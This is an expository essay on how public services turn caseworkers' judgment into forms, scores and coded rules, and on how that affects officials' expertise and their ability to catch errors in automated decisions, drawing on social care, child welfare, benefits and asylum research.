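# Turning public-service judgment into procedures, and what this does to human oversight of AI

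## Discretion, tacit knowledge and the argument in four steps

Officials decide individual cases in public services such as welfare, social care, child protection and schooling. Law and policy set the terms of these decisions, but a good part of each decision depends on the official's judgment. Governments have turned much of that judgment into forms, scores and written rules, and they increasingly use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do the resulting work. Many governments also expect officials to catch the software's mistakes, which requires some of the same judgment.

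An ordinary decision in English social care illustrates most of the concepts involved. Suppose a woman of 82 with arthritis asks her local council for help at home, and a caseworker visits her. The caseworker first decides whether the council owes her any help. *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015* (2015) set three conditions. Her needs must arise from a physical or mental impairment or illness, they must leave her unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes (such as maintaining nutrition, keeping clean and using her home safely), and the result must be an actual or likely "significant impact" on her well-being. If she meets all three, the caseworker then judges how much help would meet those needs.

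Applying the "two or more" test takes judgment as well as counting. The woman also counts as unable to dress if she can do it alone but only in significant pain, at some danger to her health, or in significantly longer than would normally be expected. Nottinghamshire County Council's practice manual, *Understanding and applying eligibility criteria*, leaves it to the assessor's "own professional judgement" to decide how long dressing normally takes. Her arthritis may also be worse in winter. Where needs fluctuate, the regulations require the council to consider her circumstances over whatever period it thinks necessary, and a caseworker who looks at two weeks in July may reach a different answer from one who looks at the whole year. Discretion is this room to choose among outcomes in a particular case, whether the law grants it or it arises in practice.

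Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is set before a case arises, from standards, whose content is set when somebody applies them. English social care uses both. Wirral Council's *Charging and paying for adult care services* gives the rule that anyone with more than £23,250 in savings or other capital pays the full cost of their care. The "significant impact" test for Care Act support is a standard, and Shelter's *Eligibility for Care Act support* points out that the law does not define "significant".

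The choice between rules and standards depends partly on cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observed that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. If a rule costs F more to write, and a standard costs c more each time it is used, the rule becomes cheaper once the number of cases exceeds F/c. A large agency that decides the same question many thousands of times will often pass that point. However, this calculation leaves out mistakes. Rules tend to be over- and underinclusive, catching some cases they should not and missing some they should catch. In Wirral, a person with £23,300 pays in full and a neighbour with £23,200 pays only a contribution, although the two can afford nearly the same.

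Codification means restating judgment as written rules, required inputs, scores, thresholds or performance measures. It does not always remove the judgment. Shelter describes how, before 2015, English councils sorted needs into four bands (critical, substantial, moderate and low) and each council chose the band at which it would provide services. Someone still had to decide whether a given need was substantial or moderate.

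### Why front-line officials have discretion

The standard account of such officials is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Lipsky argued that their decisions, taken together, become the policy of the agency. If a council's caseworkers read "significant" strictly, the council has a strict care policy, whatever its elected members intended.

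Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion persists in these jobs. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format. The work also requires responding to the individual, because the public wants agencies to be compassionate and flexible as well as impartial. Finally, discretion helps workers think better of themselves and gives clients the sense that workers can help them, which lends the welfare state some legitimacy. Software that handled complicated situations well would weaken the first reason but leave the other two largely unaffected.

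Managers have their own reasons for narrowing discretion. They answer for results, costs and anything that exposes the agency to criticism, while their staff want to get through a heavy workload safely and keep their autonomy. Staff can also use discretion badly. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, adopted a rule that applicants would receive offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees objected, particularly on behalf of the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. Lipsky recounts how they defeated the rule by stretching its provisions for exceptions, telling favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and finding some lost files but not others.

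Doctors in US Veterans Administration hospitals bent rules in their patients' favour. The hospitals were allowed to treat only those outpatients who were awaiting admission, so doctors apparently gave that status to people they never expected to admit. When the system began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 people to 73 in five months.

More rules do not necessarily mean less discretion. Lipsky noted that welfare regulations were so extensive, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* describes the argument of some later commentators that procedures, budgets and surveillance had ended front-line discretion, and credits Lipsky with a robust challenge to it. Software complicates this dispute. Boston's clerks kept their discretion largely by controlling the files,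 and they would have had much less of it if a program had issued the housing offers itself.

### What officials know and cannot write down

The caseworker could give reasons why the woman with arthritis needs a visit every morning, but she probably could not list everything that led her to that conclusion, such as how the woman got out of her chair or what the kitchen looked like. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He gave everyday examples. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but have to learn diagnosis at the bedside.

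Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A person who attends to a whole (the face, the disease, the ride) relies on many particulars without attending to them, and shifting attention to the particulars disrupts the performance. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Analysis can still make part of a skill explicit. Motion studies, for instance, identify some of its movements. But Polanyi held that such studies are always incomplete, because the learner has to discover how to combine the movements by practising, often under a teacher. A profession that stops practising therefore has no complete manual to rely on.

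Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge extends naturally to casework, though he did not write about it, and recent research on public management describes front-line knowledge in similar terms. ANZSOG's *Street-level bureaucrats and professional knowledge* (2025), a summary of work by Larsen, Møller and Raaphorst, describes this knowledge as a combination of general principles and concrete experience of clients.

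Officials could write down much of what they leave unsaid. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes this "relational" tacit knowledge from kinds that are harder to put into words. It is tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what a colleague needs to be told. A caseworker who knows which local care agency tends to cancel weekend visits has this kind of knowledge, and the council could easily put it on a form. "Somatic" knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and Collins thinks people could in principle spell it out too. "Collective" knowledge comes from taking part in the life of a society. Collins sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that a future discovery could change this. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging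 how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on what the community accepts. Deciding whether someone takes "significantly longer than would normally be expected" to dress seems to call for the same kind of knowledge.

The three usually occur together, and Collins adds that they feel alike to the people who experience them. This makes codification risky, because when staff leave something unsaid, an agency designing a form cannot easily tell whether it is a habit that nobody has recorded or a judgment that no form can capture.

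### The claim and what would count against it

The causal claim has four steps. First, agencies restate judgment as rules, inputs and scores (codification). This makes the work easier to give to software, which then does a task that an official used to do (substitution). Officials who no longer do the task lose the skill, or newcomers never acquire it (deskilling). Without that skill, the people who are supposed to check the software miss its mistakes (uncaught errors). Any of these steps could fail separately.

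The argument assumes that codification changes what officials do. Boston is the obvious counterexample, and the argument would fail at its first step if evidence showed that caseworkers generally reach the decision they prefer and fill in the form afterwards.

The claim that codification leads to substitution would look weak if agencies automated uncodified work just as readily as codified work. They might, because software that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the skill in words. An agency may also write the rules because it has already decided to buy the software, in which case codification is a step in the automation and not an independent cause of it.

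Comparing officials who use the software with similar officials who do not, on cases that both groups decide unaided, would test the claim that the software erodes expertise. Equal performance would count against the claim, and better performance by the software's users would count against it more heavily. The users could well do better if the software handled routine cases and left them more time for difficult ones. If skill had already declined before the software arrived, that would point to other causes, such as staff turnover or the forms themselves.

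Long before they had computers, officials made mistakes that nobody caught, so uncaught errors need a comparison too. If experienced reviewers miss as many machine errors as inexperienced ones, lost expertise cannot explain the misses. Another possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence against it. This bias may affect experts as well as novices.

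The full argument requires all four steps to hold in the same service. Evidence of codification in schools, deskilling in one profession and missed errors in a welfare office would make the argument plausible, but it would not show that the whole sequence had ever occurred in one service.

### What it takes to catch an error

Suppose a program gives the woman with arthritis seven hours of help a week because somebody recorded that she can dress herself. Someone correcting this needs the expertise to recognise that seven hours is too little for a person in her condition. They also need information about her and about the program's input, time to look into the case, and the authority to override the result, meaning to replace it with another. Together these make up oversight capacity.

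Shortages of skill, information and time are much older than AI. Lipsky described street-level bureaucrats whose caseloads forced them to act without considering whether more information would be worth the effort, and cited an observer who found that one court handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. New lawyers arrived in legal services offices with no training in dealing with clients. A caseworker who has the skill, information and time may still lack the authority to change the seven hours if the agency has removed the option.

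Some welfare agencies cut staff and contact with cases, while others kept their assessors but withdrew their power to override results. Both changes can leave errors uncorrected, but those errors support the claim about deskilling only if they come from a failure of expertise. Assessors who saw that a result was wrong but could not change it evidently still had their expertise, and more training would have done little for the people affected.

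### Rule-based systems and learned models

Many "algorithmic" systems in welfare administration use no machine learning. They are rule-based, which means they apply decision rules written by people, whereas a learned model derives its decision pattern from data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes the benefits eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California (ACCESS, TIERS and CalWIN) as rule-based, and traces their typical failures to wrongly coded rules or to software that distorts policy. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania is a learned model. It uses logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, on past child welfare records to score a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Large language models are also learned models, but an outside company usually trains them for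 general purposes.

The claim applies to both rule-based systems and learned models, but somewhat differently. A rule-based system cannot exist until somebody has codified the decision, so codification is linked to substitution almost by definition. A learned model does not need written rules. Such models are now routinely used for face recognition, which was Polanyi's example of a skill that people cannot put into words. But a model like Allegheny's does need records in a consistent form, which earlier codification often produced. This requirement is weaker for language models, because they can work from ordinary text.

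Each kind of system also makes different errors, which take different expertise to find. A wrong rule affects every case that meets its conditions. Someone who knows the policy can in principle find it by reading the code, although Rystrøm and colleagues caution that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for a person to follow. Experts can inspect the weights in a simple model such as Allegheny's, but they have to test how more complex models behave across many cases. Language models can also produce a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the output came about, which may strengthen automation bias. AI agents carry out a series of actions on their own, so somebody has to monitor the process while it runs, as well as check each result afterwards.

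Research has not separated these categories well. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 gave too little detail to identify the type of system studied. Only 11 reported empirical work on general-purpose models, and none on agents. Most of what researchers know about officials and automated decisions therefore comes from older kinds of software than governments are now starting to adopt.

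## How judgment is turned into forms, scores and rules

An agency that wants its officials to treat cases alike, with or without software, first has to decide what they will record about each person. The political scientist James C. Scott gave a general account of this kind of simplification in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). A central government cannot know a village as its inhabitants do, so it makes society "legible" by introducing fixed surnames, standard measures and land maps, which allow an official who has never visited the village to tax it. Scott's main example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters interested in timber yields replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse, because clearing the old forest had disrupted the undergrowth, insects and fungi that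 kept the soil fertile, none of which the foresters had included in their tables.

Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how that such schemes leave out but, he argued, depend on. For example, production slows or stops when workers on a work-to-rule strike follow the rulebook exactly. He did not object to simplification itself, which governments also need for vaccination and famine relief. The disasters he studied, such as Soviet collectivisation, also required an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist. A benefits form in a democracy is a much milder case. Scott's argument helps predict what kind of knowledge the form will leave out, but is less useful for predicting how much harm this will do.

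### From a home visit to a number of hours

An invented example shows how codification works step by step. Suppose a council replaces its caseworkers' judgment about home help with a score.

The council first chooses four factors to score, which are moving about, memory, washing and dressing, and preparing meals. It then limits the answers for each to 0 for no difficulty, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. It gives the four items equal weight, adds them up, and sets thresholds at 5 and 8 to decide the award. A person who scores below 5 gets nothing, one who scores 5 to 7 gets five hours of help a week, and one who scores 8 or more gets fourteen hours, enough for an hour every morning and every evening. Finally, managers start to measure caseworkers by how often their awards match the score.

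Walter is 81 and lives alone. He is moderately unsteady on his feet and moderately forgetful. Either problem would be manageable alone, since an unsteady person with a good memory uses a walking frame, and a forgetful person with good balance rarely falls. Walter forgets his frame and has fallen twice at night. A caseworker free to decide would send someone every morning and evening. Joan has small difficulties with most things and moderate difficulty with cooking, but she lives with a daughter who cooks for her.

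| Item | Walter | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Moving about | 2 | 1 |
| Memory | 2 | 1 |
| Washing and dressing | 0 | 1 |
| Preparing meals | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Help per week | none | 5 hours |

The council left out some of what the caseworker knew when it chose the form's factors, which include neither falls nor living alone. The fixed answers left out more, since "moderate" covers both a man who misses appointments and a man who leaves his frame by the bed every night. The greatest loss for Walter came from adding up the items, which assumes that each problem does the same harm whatever else is wrong. The bands then turned a one-point difference between him and Joan into a five-hour difference.

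The council could fix the sum by adding the product of the scores for moving about and memory. Walter would then gain 2 × 2 = 4 points and reach 8, which would give him fourteen hours, while Joan would gain one point and stay in her band. But someone has to know beforehand which combinations matter, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from six with four items to 5,356 with 104 items, a size that some US child welfare agencies use.

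Walter's caseworker can accept the result, or award help anyway and worsen her compliance figures. She can also record his memory problem as "severe". If she does, his total becomes 5, he gets five hours, and her figures look perfect, but his file contains a false statement about his memory.

A model by the Norwegian philosopher Anders Molander helps to explain why the pressure falls on the inputs. *Caseworkers on the digital streets* (Kvakic and Larsson, 2024) applies it to child welfare. In the model, an official gets from information to a conclusion using a "warrant", the rules and guidelines that justify the step, and a weaker warrant leaves more discretion. Officials need one warrant to decide what kind of case they have and another to decide what to do about it. The council has tightened both by using weights to determine how needy Walter is and bands to determine what he gets, so almost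 the only discretion left to the caseworker is the choice between "moderate" and "severe".

### What caseworkers keep off the record

Danish job centres sort unemployed people on cash benefits into two main categories. People who could take a full-time job within three months belong in "match group 2.2" and must actively look for work or risk losing benefits. People with problems beyond unemployment belong in group 2.3 and first receive training or other support. Petersen and three colleagues studied a job centre in the Copenhagen region through four weeks of fieldwork and by observing and interviewing seven caseworkers (Petersen 2021, *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*).

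The caseworkers found two categories too few, so they added their own. A "light" 2.3 might manage a part-time job with the right support, while a "heavy" one had medical or other problems that made a job unrealistic. These labels affected what people received. One caseworker invited only "the best 2.3's" to a course on job skills. Another had a "heavy" 2.2 client, whom the study calls Lene, who already struggled to get up in the morning. The rules required Lene to make two job applications a week. Her caseworker asked for two in a fortnight, expecting that reporting Lene to the sanctions team would only make her worse.

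The caseworkers never wrote the labels down. Citizens have a right to read their files, and the staff did not want people to find themselves described as "heavy". They also feared that a label would stay with a client after the behaviour had stopped. One caseworker had taken over a client whom a colleague called aggressive, but saw no aggression. Another reason was that the municipality wanted an AI model to predict long-term unemployment, and the caseworkers were content for it to lack the information it needed.

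This is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because the caseworkers could have written it down but chose not to. Their choice left the model's developers with poor data. The developers wanted to know why people left a match group, but the most common recorded reasons were "other" and "change to other match group".

The information caseworkers did record was also unreliable. Placing someone in group 2.3 required documents, usually medical ones, and managers restricted these placements because politicians wanted more people in work. One caseworker said that "you have to be almost dead" to qualify. A man who had not worked for eight years was still in group 2.2, although his caseworker did not believe he could start a job within three months. A model trained on these records would treat him as an example of someone who could.

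Petersen sympathizes with the caseworkers' moral reasons for silence, but silence also disadvantages clients. The unofficial labels included "the lazy" and people who "(try to) cheat". A client whom staff consider lazy may get less help, and she cannot dispute the label because it is not in her file.

Records also tend to omit discussion among colleagues. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) draws on a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers and on follow-up interviews. It points out that job centres record each decision as the work of one caseworker, although caseworkers rely on each other's notes and ask for a second view when they get stuck. Software designed from these records would support caseworkers as if they decided alone, which they rarely do.

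### Wrong rules in Colorado

Codification can also fail where the law already provides a clear rule, because someone has to translate that rule into code. In 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, a rule-based system that decides eligibility for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and other benefits. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron used the system's release notes to show that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007.

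One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. Newspapers reported the problem, but the state still took about two years to fix it. Another rule excluded pregnant women because they were not in an "approved facility". Some mistakes benefited applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and calculations in the hundreds of thousands.

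She attributes such errors partly to programmers' limited knowledge of benefits policy and partly to yes-or-no questions being easier to code. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps but made six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

A missing option on a form can have the same effect as a wrong rule. In 2005, Florida's online application for benefits had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. Eligibility workers could not help them because the online form was the only way to apply. The timing of an automated check can also affect who keeps their benefits. Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* describes how the Social Security Administration's software checked the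 assets of people on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, immediately after paying them. The payment then counted as an asset, and some of them lost their benefits.

Colorado's eligibility workers were responsible for reviewing CBMS's results before they became final. Citron suspects that many trusted the computer too much. But some clearly knew it was wrong, because they entered fictitious data to get around its errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The staff had the expertise to deal with the errors these pages covered, but no legitimate way to use it.

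The rules did not get much easier to change as the system aged. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, and in 2017 reviewers flagged more than $43 million in improper Medicaid payments caused by system defects. Technical assessments in 2025 found years of quick fixes so entangled that even small changes were risky. The state has decided to rebuild the system for an estimated $140 million to $190 million, and its contract with the current vendor ends in June 2027. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards treats writing a rule as a one-time cost, but an agency that puts its rules into software also has to pay to keep them correct.

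### Working backwards from the result

Staff who cannot change a rule can often change the information it is applied to. Saxena and Guha (2023) document this in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that looks after children for the state. Over two years, they observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

The agency has to use the 104-item Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). Its designers meant it to help people share information about a child and plan care. An algorithm now also uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and calculate how much the state pays the foster parents.

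CANS describes how a child has behaved over the past 30 days. One child at the agency became seriously ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. The form had no place for this predictable need, so staff raised the scores in advance. A clinical therapist also complained that scores can worsen while treatment is working, because children often behave worse when therapy begins to address their trauma.

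The link to payment gave staff further reasons to adjust the scores. Good foster homes were scarce and the basic rate was low, so a higher score could keep a child from moving again. Staff repeated the assessment every six months, so foster parents who helped a child improve lost income. Some foster parents exaggerated problems and insisted on being paid what they had received for the previous child. When residential centres had no room, staff changed the scores to fit an available placement. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to adjust scores without attracting attention.

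A program director denied that this was cheating. The assessment was basically policy, she said, and "we interpret it and bend it however necessary". In Saxena and Guha's terms, staff applied CANS as a standard, although the state expected them to apply it as a rule.

These adjustments suggest that codification does not simply replace judgment. Like the clerks in Boston, the staff often knew what result they wanted before they completed the paperwork. Yet the scores still constrained them, since 80 percent of those interviewed said they had to use the placement CANS recommended. Staff had to express their judgment by misstating a child's needs. As a result, some children went to therapy they did not need, and the agency's data no longer showed how ill its children were, so any model trained on such data would learn the adjustments along with the needs.

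Saxena and Guha studied one agency and mostly interviewed its experienced staff. They did not measure how many scores staff changed, or whether the changes left children better off. They also warn against assuming that officials always adjust scores for their clients' sake. They cite an earlier study in which therapists, who earn money by treating needs, recorded more needs on CANS than caseworkers did. For a caseworker, each recorded need meant more appointments to arrange.

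Managers sometimes respond to such independence by requiring staff to use the tool. Saxena and Guha report that Allegheny County first made its screening tool voluntary, then made it mandatory when too few staff used it. Once officials are judged on compliance, they risk more by disagreeing openly and are more tempted to change the inputs quietly. A teacher judged by test scores may face a similar temptation.

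Official descriptions of government software seldom mention this work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian government's AI register and found that the entries describe the systems' technical capabilities but obscure the discretion and training that staff need to operate them.

### The case for codification

Discretion has a drawback that is hard to see in a single case but obvious when researchers compare officials who do the same job. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum decisions in the United States, using databases that included 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Courts assigned nearly all cases to their judges at random, so judges in the same building should have received similar mixes of strong and weak claims.

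In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. In New York, the rates for Albanians ranged from 5 to 96 percent. One Los Angeles judge granted 9 percent of 117 Chinese claims, while a colleague granted 81 percent of 118. Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. If both Los Angeles judges had had the court's average 36 percent chance of granting each claim, their grant rates would usually have been within nine percentage points of that average. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, neither of which affects whether an applicant faces persecution.

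TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) found that differences between judges persisted eleven years after the same research group first reported them and the US attorney general ordered a review. Kvakic and Larsson mention that Norwegian child welfare services have also been criticized for handling similar cases differently from one municipality to the next.

Walter's missing point seems a small problem compared with a gap between 5 and 88 percent. A crude rule can be more accurate on average than good judges because its decisions vary less. The average squared error of a set of decisions equals the square of their bias (how far the average decision is from the right one) plus their variance (how widely the decisions scatter). Suppose somebody needs ten hours of help. If caseworkers award ten hours on average, with a standard deviation of four, their average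 squared error is 0² + 4² = 16. A rule that always awards seven hours has a squared error of 3² + 0² = 9. But Walter needs fourteen hours and the rule applied to him gives him none, so its squared error in his case is 14² = 196. Codification therefore works best where people with the same score are alike.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Colorado's software applied the same unlawful income limit to every cancer patient. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues point out that a judge who grants far more claims than the rest of the court may be the one deciding fairly. A rule that forced all judges towards the average could therefore make some decisions worse. *Refugee Roulette* recommends better training and stronger appeals rather than quotas.

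Written rules also make errors easier to find and correct, as Colorado's failures show. Lawyers could compare the code with the statute and show that the income limit was illegal, and a single correction then protected every later patient. An applicant who loses before a judge with a 5 percent grant rate can appeal, but winning the appeal does little for the next applicant. This advantage depends on people being able to read the rule. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one US state agency has claimed its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If those rules exist only inside a learned model, lawyers have no text to compare with the statute.

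### Codifying part of a decision

American researchers had found such differences elsewhere before they found them in asylum, as the phrase "déjà vu" in the subtitle of Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* indicates. The Social Security Administration had faced the problem in disability benefits, where claimants qualify only if they cannot do any job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. Vocational experts used to testify at hearings about which jobs a claimant could still do, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. In 1978 the agency replaced much of this testimony with a table, usually called the grid, which gives a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience.

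Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, challenged the grid. The judge at her hearing found that she could still do light work, and under the grid she was not disabled. An appeals court ruled that the agency should have named specific jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court sided with the agency. The law entitled Campbell to an individual decision about her abilities, but the number of suitable jobs in the country was the same for everyone like her, and the Court saw no reason to reargue it at each hearing.

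The grid also has sharp cutoffs. At 55, with the same capacity, schooling and unskilled work history, Campbell would have counted as disabled. But under the regulations, judges were not to apply the age categories mechanically in borderline cases, and the grid was binding only if it described the claimant accurately. The agency had codified a fact about the labour market and left a judge to assess the person, whereas Walter's council codified the assessment of the person, where differences between individuals matter most.

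The Wisconsin agency limited codification in another way. Its directors worried that only some teams were applying its approach to childhood trauma, so they developed a tool called 7ei, with seven headings such as relationships, regulation of emotions and the capacity of caregivers. Teams discuss a case under each heading and score it. A falling score leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor and a plan of action, but no score determines a placement or a payment. Only one member of each team learns the detailed scoring criteria, which leaves the others free to talk about the child.

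Staff had little reason to falsify these scores, and Saxena and Guha found that they used 7ei far more willingly than CANS. But 7ei required continuing training, specialist supervision and regular meetings in an agency that was always short of staff. The evidence that it improved results comes mainly from the staff's own accounts, and staff found it much less useful when a court made the decision.

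## Whether codified work is easier to hand over to AI

A judge who uses the disability grid looks up four facts about a claimant and reads off the finding. A computer could do the same, but it could not have replaced the vocational experts who used to testify at hearings unless somebody had first worked out how they reached their opinions. This is the intuitive reason to expect codified work to pass to software. The reasoning fits older government systems well, but it is much weaker for AI that learns from examples.

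### Student grants and speeding fines in the Netherlands

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) give the standard account of the handover in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, which distinguishes three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide the cases and computers at most store the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials fill in fixed templates on a computer, and the software proposes or makes many of the decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the most important staff are the designers who turn the law into code.

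Dutch student grants went through all three stages. Officials at the State Student Grants Department once judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers with bad accounts, and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

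The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But printing from templates required a fixed list of possible decisions. That list required a standard way of assessing applicants, which determined what information to collect. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. Ten years later the form processors began to disappear too, as students entered their own data.

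Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, so a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why the driver had been in a hurry. That year the government moved traffic offences into administrative law and introduced a large computer system. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central agency sent out fixed fines without anyone assessing the case. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing.

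The grants department worked backwards from the printer, and the traffic law arrived together with its computers, so codification did not come first and tempt the government to automate in either service. Both histories suggest that it was a step in the automation, which fits the sceptical reading of the causal claim. It was still necessary, because software could not calculate a grant until somebody had fixed the criteria. Bovens and Zouridis also describe an influence in both directions, since having software gives an agency's managers more reason to standardize the work, and standardized work is easier to put into the next system.

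They expected automation to come more easily where the law has an if/then structure than where it lists interests for an official to weigh. It also helps if an agency is centralized and handles thousands of similar cases, and if its lawyers and system designers want the change and have the support of managers who value efficiency. They limited their claim to such "decision-making factories" and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

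*Automated Discretion*, a 2020 update by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, reports that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014, and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that people submit each year. Civil servants still handled the child benefit cases with an international element, such as a child born abroad, because the data were often not available digitally or the law was too complicated or expensive to translate into code.

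These exceptions are better evidence than the history of student grants, because the agency and its managers were the same and only the cases differed. The cases that were harder to codify stayed with people. But difficulty of codifying does not explain all the work that people kept. The tax authority gave its officials the returns that its fraud-risk rules had flagged, presumably because it wanted someone to check them.

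Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts in both Dutch services could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the ageing software. Lawyers would therefore have found these rules harder to check than Colorado's.

### Routine tasks and mechanical actions

Economists have tested a similar idea on the whole labour market. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task "routine" if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Other tasks are nonroutine, and they quote Polanyi to explain why: people can do these things without knowing the rules well enough to program them. Their model of production is

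Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where Q is output, L_R and L_N are routine and nonroutine labour, and C is computer capital. Routine labour and computers are simply added together, so one can fully replace the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper and employers buy more of them. The model therefore predicts that people will move out of routine tasks and into nonroutine ones.

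American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this prediction. Routine work declined from the 1970s, mainly in industries that were computerizing quickly. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same industries showed only small shifts. This is good evidence that software replaced rule-following work in the economy at large. But it doesn't test the effect of codification, because Autor and colleagues take the division between routine and nonroutine tasks as given, while a council that gives its caseworkers a scoring form is trying to make nonroutine work routine.

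One of their footnotes comes closer to describing what such a council does. It cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A speed camera cannot assess a driver as a police officer can, but it does not need to, because the law no longer requires a judgment about the driver.

Harry Collins, whose kinds of tacit knowledge came up earlier, and the philosopher Martin Kusch draw a different distinction. *The Shape of Actions* (Collins and Kusch 1999) separates "mimeomorphic" actions, such as swinging a golf club, from "polimorphic" ones, such as writing a love letter. People want a golf swing to be the same every time, but they expect a love letter to vary with the social context. DevelopSense, a software tester's blog that discusses the book, gives filling out a form as another example of a mimeomorphic action. Machines can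 mimic mimeomorphic actions, but *Ways of going on*, which applies the distinction to medicine, points out that some are too complex to mechanize.

On this view, an official who adds up scores as instructed is already acting like a machine, so the agency loses little more by replacing the official with one. But officials often only appear to act this way. When the Wisconsin staff filled in the CANS assessment, they were working out which answers would get a child a suitable home, and that depended heavily on the context. A manager who saw only the completed forms could easily have mistaken this for clerical work.

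Software can replace a worker without reproducing everything the worker did. Autor and colleagues mention cash machines, which took over much of the bank teller's job although they could not check signatures or make polite conversation. Bank customers could do without the conversation, but a child might lose much more if software replaced a caseworker who had been quietly correcting the form.

### A test among Dutch inspectors

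Much of this literature assumes that automation leaves officials with less discretion. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested this assumption in *Automation and discretion* by surveying inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit places such as slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms. The authority was introducing INSPECT, a system that generated a verdict, which might include a fine, from the observations inspectors entered. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, 82 used the system.

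The survey measured three aspects of inspectors' enforcement style. "Legal" means applying rules strictly and stressing sanctions, "facilitation" means explaining the rules and weighing mitigating circumstances, and "accommodation" means considering the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors. De Boer and Raaphorst expected INSPECT to make inspectors feel they had less discretion, and thereby make them more legal and less facilitating and accommodating.

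As predicted, INSPECT's users were slightly more legal in style (a standardized coefficient of 0.10, p = 0.04). Contrary to the prediction, they were also somewhat more accommodating, and they did not differ clearly in facilitation. They reported less discretion, but the effect was small (−0.09) and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.07). Perceived discretion did not explain the differences in style. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest, as one alternative explanation, that the software nudged inspectors towards rules and consistency without making them feel less free.

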